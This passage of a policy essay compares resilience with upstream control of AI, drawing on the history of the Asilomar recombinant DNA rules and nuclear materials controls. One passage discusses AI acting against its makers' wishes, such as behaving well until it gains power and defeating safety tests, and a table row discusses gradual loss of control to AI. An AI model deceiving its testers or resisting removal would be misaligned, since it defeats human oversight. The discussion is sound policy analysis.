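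A single barrier can also fail all at once if a model leaks or someone finds a cheaper way to train one. Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, partly because many defences work regardless of who built the attacker's tools. A company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one whether the customer learned the sequence from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. This check is downstream of AI but upstream of the pathogen. It works only if attackers need to buy synthetic DNA, so the case for resilience against biological attack depends partly on input controls.

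### Adapting to what has already spread

Bernardi and colleagues call for *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They want it to complement controls on AI systems, which they expect to weaken as costs fall. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Adaptation can come before or after a harmful use succeeds.

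| Threat | Avoid the harmful use | Defend against it | Repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked videos in an election | Make election interference a crime | Help voters and platforms spot fakes | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote |
| Terrorist cyberattack on a power grid | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers | Find and fix weak software | Keep backup power and rehearse a restart |
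| Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation in critical roles | Require human approval and audits | Remove harmful systems from those roles |

Society has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, and check whether they worked. In the decision rule, this preparation raises $a_L$, the share of harm that late action can avert, so a well-prepared society can wait for better evidence before it restricts anything. The last row of the table is the least reassuring, because the repair depends on people still having the power to remove the system.

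### Four tools and what they need

*Rules on applications* govern what people do with a technology in a particular field. Mueller would have aviation regulators set standards for AI in flight control, where an error could kill hundreds, rather than have one rule cover all AI. This approach needs competent regulators in every field, and Wheeler doubts that governments are agile enough. Even a category such as insurance can be too broad for one rule, since it covers both deciding claims and reading scanned forms. Aviation is also an awkward example for those who would regulate only use. As an article in Lawfare points out, US regulators approve a new aeroplane before it flies, and also decide who may fly it and how owners must maintain it.

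*Liability* makes someone pay for the harm and leaves them to work out how to prevent it. Under US law, credit card holders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. This works because fraud is frequent, the losses are easy to count, and the bank can pay. Many AI harms lack these features. Kolt (2024) thinks AI companies are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause, so they will spend too little on safety. Victims may also struggle to prove what caused the harm, as researchers still do with the effects of social media. Courts cannot collect more than a company owns, so liability is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the company's assets.

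*Monitoring of use* provides the evidence that the other tools depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know very little about how attackers actually use AI, because the public incident database draws on news reports. Mandatory reporting could help if companies notice incidents and the law covers them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds important gaps in the European duty to report. It illustrates the risks of underreporting with a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal that came to light only later.

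*Hardening of targets* makes attacks less likely to succeed and easier to recover from. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that search software for flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders could test their own systems more deeply, and fuzzers became a standard part of defence. Defenders need the same chance to use AI before attackers strike. Schools, hospitals and small public agencies often lack the money and staff to do this. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

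Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected of the defences against AI risk and want it to become central. Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation for the neglect. A president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order, whereas resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation from many agencies. They admit that the US government is bad at this, so making resilience central depends on governments becoming much better at it.

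### Harm that is fast or permanent

All four tools depend on someone noticing the harm in time and on people being able to repair enough of the damage. Supporters of upstream control argue that this is not safe to assume. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects, but a pathogen or an AI system out of human control might leave only days to respond. Bernardi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some risks could do permanent damage if they go unchecked even briefly. Because nobody can defend well against a nuclear weapon, governments try to limit who has one.

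The writer Derek Thompson accepts much of the normal-technology view about jobs but rejects it about safety. His essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), which Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary rules on what companies may release. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first may later stop resembling earlier technologies. It still holds that the normal-technology view's policy conclusions may be right, because slowing defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

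Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restriction would gain little time. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so they want governments to use those months to strengthen defences. They do not oppose every early measure. They say testing a model before release could give defenders a head start, and they consider chip export controls a modest step. They also point to an earlier sudden shift, when internet worms first appeared and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders eventually caught up without restricting access to computers.

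If restrictions fail within months, this reply is right that relying on them alone would be reckless, but resilience could fail too. The internet example is encouraging only about damage that people can repair, such as a website outage, and nobody can reverse a large pandemic.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch AI that acts against its makers' wishes by testing it on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, for example, would reveal the fault long before anyone gave it an important job. A system might behave well only until it gained power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it. Their opponents think a superintelligent system could defeat any test. The two sides disagree partly about whether small failures will give warning of large ones.

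Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changes its policy still cannot recall a model that people have already copied.

The two sides agree on some measures. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the expertise and legal powers to regulate AI now, while imposing few burdens on companies. They fear that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they recommend whistleblower protection and reporting by developers. Both sides can support these measures without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

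### Where the two sides part

Most of what remains in dispute comes down to four questions, and each has arisen with an earlier technology.

1. Can people see a danger before it hurts anyone? Campaigners for a ban think they already have, while Mueller expects most early guesses to be wrong. Biologists had to make such a guess about recombinant DNA.
2. Do controls on inputs hold once the knowledge has spread? Kapoor and Narayanan think uranium was a real bottleneck and that AI has no equivalent. Supporters of rationing chips think AI has one, at least for now.
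3. Is it too late to act once a product is everywhere? The downstream view needs late action to work reasonably well. CFCs were in wide use before anyone knew that they damaged the ozone layer.
4. Will researchers hold back from work they want to do? If they will, upstream control can be cheap and fairly gentle. If they won't, governments have to enforce it, with the licences and surveillance that its critics fear. Gain-of-function research put this question to scientists whose experiments might help to prevent a pandemic or might start one.

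## Can a danger be recognised before anyone is harmed? Recombinant DNA

Biologists had to judge the danger of recombinant DNA before it had hurt anyone. The argument began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. He planned to join genes from bacteria to SV40, a monkey virus, and his group also meant to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 gives hamsters tumours, and human cells infected with it in a dish come to look like tumour cells, but nobody knew whether it could give people cancer.

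Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's group, described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, was alarmed and telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he was well placed to know what happened but also had a stake in the story. In his account, Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he told Pollack that he would postpone putting the DNA into *E. coli*. Biologists in Europe had similar worries. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer course in Sicily where Berg lectured on his work and about eighty people discussed the hazards of genetic engineering until midnight.

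Berg also wanted a conference on tumour viruses, and about 100 scientists met for one in January 1973. They had some evidence about the risk because SV40 had accidentally contaminated early batches of polio vaccine. The available information on several million recipients showed no change in the rate or types of cancer among them. The scientists still disagreed about how much risk to accept. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, answered that the people who died could easily have no connection to the research.

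### A voluntary pause

Joining DNA from different species was slow, skilled work until 1972, when a laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that made it much easier. The enzyme cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described what the enzyme could do. He and a colleague had used it to combine two *plasmids*, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic.

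Two researchers in the audience asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. Only half a day of the meeting was left. After about half an hour, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and they published their letter.

The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee met for one day in April 1974. In July the committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

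This *moratorium*, an agreed pause on a class of work, carried no penalty for breaking it. Everyone still seems to have observed it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written to find lessons for preparing for AI risks. Berg's committee had kept the list of experiments short, partly so that other scientists would accept it. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and argued for tighter restrictions. French funding officials imposed a similar pause when they reviewed grants that summer.

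The alarm concerned experiments that people were about to do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on dangers more than about five years away, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods of joining DNA. So the case supports the claim that specialists can notice a possible danger in work that is about to start, but it doesn't answer Mueller's objection to planning decades ahead.

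### The Asilomar meeting

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg chose the final list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until it was over.

On the second day a working group proposed elaborate restrictions for experiments with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause them. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end the pause without the restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

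On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists what might happen to them in court if the research hurt someone. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement.

The next morning the participants quickly agreed that the pause was over and that work should go on with safeguards. Then they argued about the details until lunch. Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, and only four or five people voted against it, including the Nobel laureates Watson and Joshua Lederberg. The result probably overstates how far they agreed. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Anderson, a scathing critic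 of the meeting, voted in favour because he hadn't had time to think through all the issues.

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Turning it into a full rulebook took over a year. Singer records that Fredrickson announced the finished *NIH Guidelines* on 23 June 1976.

### Two kinds of containment

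The Guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and allowed the rest under *containment*, meaning barriers between the modified organisms and the outside world. Physical containment came in four levels. Talbot describes these levels and the rules' later history in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
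| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Limited access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, and safety cabinets for some procedures |
| P3 | A separate area with air flowing inwards, and cabinets for any procedure likely to release droplets |
| P4 | Airlocks, showers on the way out, and airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through built-in gloves |

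*Biological containment*, the more original idea, meant weakening the organism itself so that it could not survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, championed it at Asilomar. Most of the scientists worked with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* taken from a patient in the 1920s that had become poor at living in the gut. Ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses counted as level EK1. For EK2, scientists altered it further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

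According to NIH's *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, EK2 required that no more than one cell in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA under conditions like those in nature. A scientist who accidentally swallowed some bacteria would probably take in a few thousand at most. At that rate, the chance that even one cell in a group of a thousand would pass on the DNA was about one in 100,000. But a litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, and if someone poured that down a drain, about 10,000 might pass it on. The risk therefore also depended on volume, and later versions of the rules required NIH's approval for certain experiments above 10 litres.

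The committee matched each type of experiment to a combination of levels. Random pieces of DNA from mammals needed strong containment because they seemed more likely to include something that infects people. Scientists could sometimes trade one barrier for the other, so random pieces of primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The rankings were educated guesses, and *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the scientists at Asilomar expected the matching to rely on intuition at first and to improve as they learned more.

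Curtiss suggested testing three things: how likely a modified organism was to escape, how likely it was to survive outside, and how likely it was to do harm once there. The danger from one experiment is then roughly the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

$$p = p_{\text{escape}} \times p_{\text{survival}} \times p_{\text{harm}}$$

Physical containment reduces the first probability and biological containment the second. The barred experiments were those for which the third looked too high to risk. They included work with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for potent toxins, and the uncontrolled release of modified organisms.

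### The trap in the barred experiments

The experiments that seemed most dangerous were also the ones that could have shown how dangerous they were. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, asked how anyone could find out "without experimenting" and "without taking a minimum of risk". According to *Trust in Science*, scientists had called for a ban because they did not know the dangers, but they would have to break the ban to study them.

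Scientists could learn a good deal about containment by studying escape and survival in bacteria that nobody feared. Before Asilomar, Anderson and his colleague William Smith had fed K-12 to people and measured how well it survived and how often it passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. The risk looked low, and they presented the results at the meeting, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to take in calculations like these.

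Harm was more difficult to test. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, proposed that NIH deliberately carry out the most worrying experiments in P4 laboratories to settle the argument. NIH scientists later did something similar, putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that gives mice tumours, into weakened K-12 and feeding the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. The results came out in 1979, eight years after Pollack's telephone call about putting a tumour virus into a gut bacterium.

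An absolute ban would have prevented this experiment. But the experiment was safe to try only because polyoma was not known to infect people and the scientists had a secure laboratory. Someone who feared an organism that could escape from any laboratory would not have accepted Handler's plan.

### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Their conclusion removed much of the reason for the strictest rules, since most of the work used K-12.

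The first substantial relaxation came only eighteen months later, on 22 December 1978. Before then, the advisory committee published a proposal, NIH held a hearing, other scientists met to discuss viruses and plant diseases, and NIH published a second proposal that filled 136 pages of the government's official journal. NIH mailed the second proposal to more than 2,500 people and then held another hearing. The revised rules lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones.

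LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the main fault of the 1976 rules may have been the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, more than their strictness. Without one, a proposal to change a rule could look like an attempt to break it. The drafters had wanted the rules to change, and the proposed Guidelines called for a review at least once a year, but they did not set out who could propose a change or how NIH would decide on it. Politics may also have slowed revision, because members of Congress were considering a new regulatory agency.

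The 1978 version added a procedure for amending the rules. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before the committee met. The committee debated it in public and voted, and then an official made the final decision. Talbot reports that the rules changed about every three months from then on. More and more experiments became exempt, and by about 1982 local committees at universities and research institutes handled most of the rest.

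In 1980 and 1981, some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar were among those who proposed abolishing the advisory committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee, which later began reviewing plans to put genes into human patients.

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most. The estimate is plausible, although as a former member he had some reason to think well of them, and nobody can know how fast research would have moved without the rules. The original pause lasted only about seven months, and after that most experiments could continue if scientists had the right laboratory. By the end of the decade researchers had made human insulin and growth hormone in bacteria. But scientists who needed one of the few high-containment laboratories had to wait much longer than the rest.

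### Prudence, false alarm or self-protection

By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant organisms, and nobody had shown that the technique made any of them hazardous. Scientists now widely agree that the research was fairly safe. The dispute is about whether people should have known this in 1975.

Walters thinks caution was right because scientists in 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm and knew that ordinary laboratory germs had infected researchers. Grace adds that people can call for caution without predicting disaster, since even an unlikely danger can justify precautions. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who wanted stricter rules, stressed that the damage might be permanent. An escaped organism can keep reproducing after people stop making it, unlike the pesticide DDT.

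If Sinsheimer was right, the rule for harms that allow no second attempt, $K_E < p\,a_E H$, applies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the loss from the delay was 3 units, one for each year, and the harm from an accident would have been 1,000. Precautions that would have averted half the harm were worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 0.6%. If they would have averted only a twentieth of it, the chance had to be above 6%. Whether Asilomar was prudent therefore depends on both how likely the danger was and how well containment would have worked.

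Grace is unsure that containment would have worked well. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. She also gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. Those procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but they would delay the end by only about a month if the organism would destroy civilisation. Containment was a reasonable defence against minor accidents but a poor one against catastrophic ones, for which only the list of barred experiments offered much protection.

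The people who call Asilomar a false alarm don't have to rely on hindsight. Anderson complained that almost nobody there had handled dangerous germs, yet they were discussing hazards "not even known to exist". The bacteriologist Bernard Davis reasoned from natural selection that bacteria carrying foreign genes would usually be at a disadvantage in nature. If more specialists in infectious disease had attended, the meeting might have reached some of Falmouth's conclusions two years earlier. But this would have justified looser rules for K-12 more than no rules at all, since we can infer little about germs that already cause disease from evidence about one feeble strain.

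The harshest criticism of Asilomar is that scientists designed it to keep other people from regulating them, and there is good evidence that they cared about avoiding outside regulation. The lawyers' threat of outside control pushed them towards agreement, and the historian Sheldon Krimsky suspects that the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length because open disagreement might have led the government to intervene. Scientists also tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack has said that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work.

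Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and asking them to keep the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Krimsky later suggested that the organisers should have invited public health and occupational safety specialists and environmental organisations, though he conceded that they might then have lost control of the discussion.

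The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg and Baltimore defend this and think the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. One working group nevertheless warned about military uses and recommended a treaty against them. The warning was well founded, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. The danger that the meeting did study, accidents, proved imaginary. Baltimore thinks natural germs have remained the more promising weapons, so leaving weapons off the agenda may have mattered less than the Soviet programme suggests.

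Letting outsiders into the decision would not necessarily have produced worse rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months. It appointed a board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. This is some evidence that the scientists' rules were not merely self-serving, although the board had heard from many of the same scientists.

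The scientists' self-interest and their precautions could both be genuine. It is less clear what they would have done if the danger had looked great enough to end the research. Grace thinks they could have moved many experiments into stricter categories, but is not sure they would have closed down a large part of their own field on a moderate suspicion of danger. Some of them believed as a moral principle that nobody should ever constrain science.

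### Why people complied

The moratorium worked without enforcement, which is unusual. The field was small, its leaders had signed the request, and the pause was short. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a similar agreement would be harder now because scientists face more competition and commercial pressure. Goodwill alone had already proved unreliable among the same scientists. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, sent potentially hazardous viruses only to laboratories that signed an agreement to take precautions, but some of the researchers who signed did not keep to it.

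Once the Guidelines were in force, researchers had a stronger reason to comply, because they could lose their funding if they broke the rules. The government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States, mainly through NIH and the National Science Foundation. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH found that he had violated both the Guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects. It penalised his existing grants and restricted his chances of winning new ones for three years. NIH could punish him for work done abroad because it funded his research.

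The rules did not apply to companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Companies followed the Guidelines anyway, and 51 had registered safety committees with NIH by 1983. They had money for good laboratories and a strong interest in avoiding lawsuits. NIH also reviewed their plans for making insulin and other drugs in bulk, and its approval could reassure the public about the products. Voluntary compliance was easier because the rules were loosening by then, and companies might have stopped complying if the rules had threatened a profitable product.

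The scientists also set their rules before many companies had a commercial reason to resist them. Berg believes Congress later lost interest in banning the research because people could see its commercial promise. If the danger had turned out to be real, that promise would have made a ban much harder to pass in 1980 than in 1975.

### The Guidelines after fifty years

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for an anniversary summit on the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited people from well beyond molecular biology, and the agenda included biological weapons, AI and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. There was no pause like that of 1974 for the summit to end, and no NIH committee was waiting to turn its conclusions into rules the next day.

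NIH may soon replace the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft biosafety policy on 19 August 2026. The current rules depend on the technique used, so they cover a harmless bacterium with an added gene but not a dangerous germ that nobody has modified. The draft would cover laboratory research with natural germs that cause human disease, modified organisms and toxins, wherever there is a known or potential risk to human health. When NIH was preparing the first Guidelines, Baltimore similarly wanted them to concentrate on DNA that might be hazardous, since DNA had been recombining in nature for aeons.

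The draft would also relax some controls. A comparison from NIH (2026) shows that a single member of a local safety committee could approve certain low-risk experiments alone, which the current rules forbid. Local committees could lower containment for moderately dangerous germs without asking NIH, though NIH would still have to approve the first request to do so for the most dangerous groups. But institutions would have to post all incident reports on a public website, including minor ones they did not need to send to NIH.

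Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH had not announced a final version by early December. Because the policy would take effect six months after publication, the old Guidelines will probably remain in force until at least June 2027. The new policy would still rely on NIH funding for its authority. It would apply to all covered research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects funded by others, but a private laboratory with no NIH money could ignore it. NIH has asked the public how to persuade such laboratories to comply.

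## Does control of materials hold once knowledge has spread? The nuclear fuel cycle

In 1939, a few physicists tried to keep the science behind the atomic bomb out of print. They failed, and since the Second World War governments have relied mainly on controlling the materials needed to make a bomb. The record of those controls is the best evidence we have on whether controlling a technology's inputs can work after the knowledge has spread.

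### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began worrying about nuclear explosives in the early 1930s. In 1935 he urged British colleagues to share dangerous results only among trusted laboratories in a few countries. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that they thought his ideas for releasing nuclear energy would not work, and they were right about the methods he was then considering. In January 1939 Szilard heard of *fission*, in which a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

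Szilard was by then in New York and wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Fermi and Szilard both believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down something unlikely and Szilard by preparing for it.

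Only one other group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, was doing similar experiments. On 2 February Szilard wrote to him that the Americans might decide to keep their results private, and promised to cable if they did. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi thought this left nothing to protect. But the number of neutrons mattered too, and nobody had published that, so Szilard and his friends tried again. They proposed by telegram that physicists submit papers as usual, to prove who was first, and that journals delay printing them. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, another American laboratory promised to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he needed credit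 for discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. As far as he knew, the scheme came from two refugees loosely connected to the Columbia group. A mistaken news release had also made his team think that Americans had already published the same finding.

In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research. Weart thinks Szilard had come very close to succeeding. That seems generous, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and American newspapers were already writing about chain reactions. Still, one refusal was enough to undo a plan that most of the other physicists had accepted, some of them reluctantly.

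Secrecy returned in 1940, as German armies overran France. Without government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to let his committee see papers on fission before printing them, and the committee held back the sensitive ones. Fermi had already agreed, under protest, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and turned to a rare material they could never get enough of, so the silence may have slowed them down. The silence also gave Soviet physicists the clue described earlier, and Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime bomb programme. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as the project's.

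### Why control moved to materials

After 1945 there was less to keep secret. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an account of how the bomb worked and how scientists had developed it. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation. Former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. They exaggerated slightly. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a plan for international control that several of the project's leading figures helped write, counted practical know-how among America's advantages, because people could gain it only by making the weapons.

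A government that understands the physics still needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb. Both are scarce and costly to make, and inspectors can measure them. *Safeguards*, a system of accounting and inspection, rely on this. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between visits. Safeguards are meant to reveal whether a government has taken material early enough for other governments to respond, but they cannot physically stop it from doing so.

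Uranium enrichment is hard to control because the same plant can make reactor fuel or weapons material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with about 3–5%, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. By widely published estimates, enriching uranium to reactor grade takes roughly three-quarters of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths.

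Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 4% uranium-235, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms. It must remove another 140 to reach 20%, and then only about 27 more to reach 90%. Effort isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it follows the same pattern. A country with a large stock of legal reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the work of enriching that uranium to 90%.

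Technology alone does not settle where peaceful nuclear use ends. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments negotiated the line between harmful and harmless uses, and that most proliferation crises arose because they disagreed about where to draw it.

### The plans of 1946

The first serious proposal for controlling materials was also the most ambitious. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, asked a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to work out a plan. The group first looked for a good inspection system and decided there wasn't one. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that inspection could not be the main safeguard if nations kept running their own nuclear industries.

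The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Nations could keep research and the safer kinds of reactor. The plan was attractive because it would give a clear warning. If no country was allowed to run an enrichment plant, the discovery of a nationally run one would be warning enough, and nobody would have to guess what its owners intended. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

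President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it considerably before doing so. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed his own plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the original American plan, Baruch's version and Gromyko's.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
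|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The authority runs the dangerous plants; private companies mine and refine | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages | The United States gives them up in stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | Early warning gives other countries time to act | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law; the veto stays |

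The talks failed within months. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention effectively ended the plan.

Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, but it was probably their least important disagreement, because if a major power broke the agreement, the others could respond with force or not at all, whatever the voting rules. The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union reveal its uranium resources while the United States still had its bombs and could withdraw. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before reliable inspection was in place. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other's military secrets.

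Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better negotiators would probably have failed too, and the Soviet archives support that conclusion.

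The Americans were relying on a shortage of uranium to hold back the Soviet bomb program. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use poor ore. But the Soviet Union was a great power willing to spend whatever the job required, and it tested a bomb in August 1949.

### A bargain over peaceful use

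In 1953 President Eisenhower took nearly the opposite approach. His *Atoms for Peace* initiative offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to use it for weapons. According to Röhrlich, Eisenhower hoped to slow the spread of weapons, but he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and give the United States the lead in shaping the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, still both promotes nuclear power and inspects it. Because governments would accept inspectors but not international ownership, the agency relies on the inspections that Oppenheimer's group had thought inadequate.

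The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to pursue disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible because the superpowers, unlike in 1946, could destroy each other and both gained from stopping other countries getting nuclear weapons.

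Today 191 states belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

India's 1974 nuclear test exposed the weakness of promises about peaceful use. The test, which India called a peaceful nuclear explosion, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to attach safeguards to their sales and to be especially careful about selling equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. This was a return to upstream control, after two decades in which the same countries had competed to export reactors. It also caused political problems, because developing countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to get technology, and a group of suppliers was now deciding what they could have.

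### Cheating, smuggling and leaving

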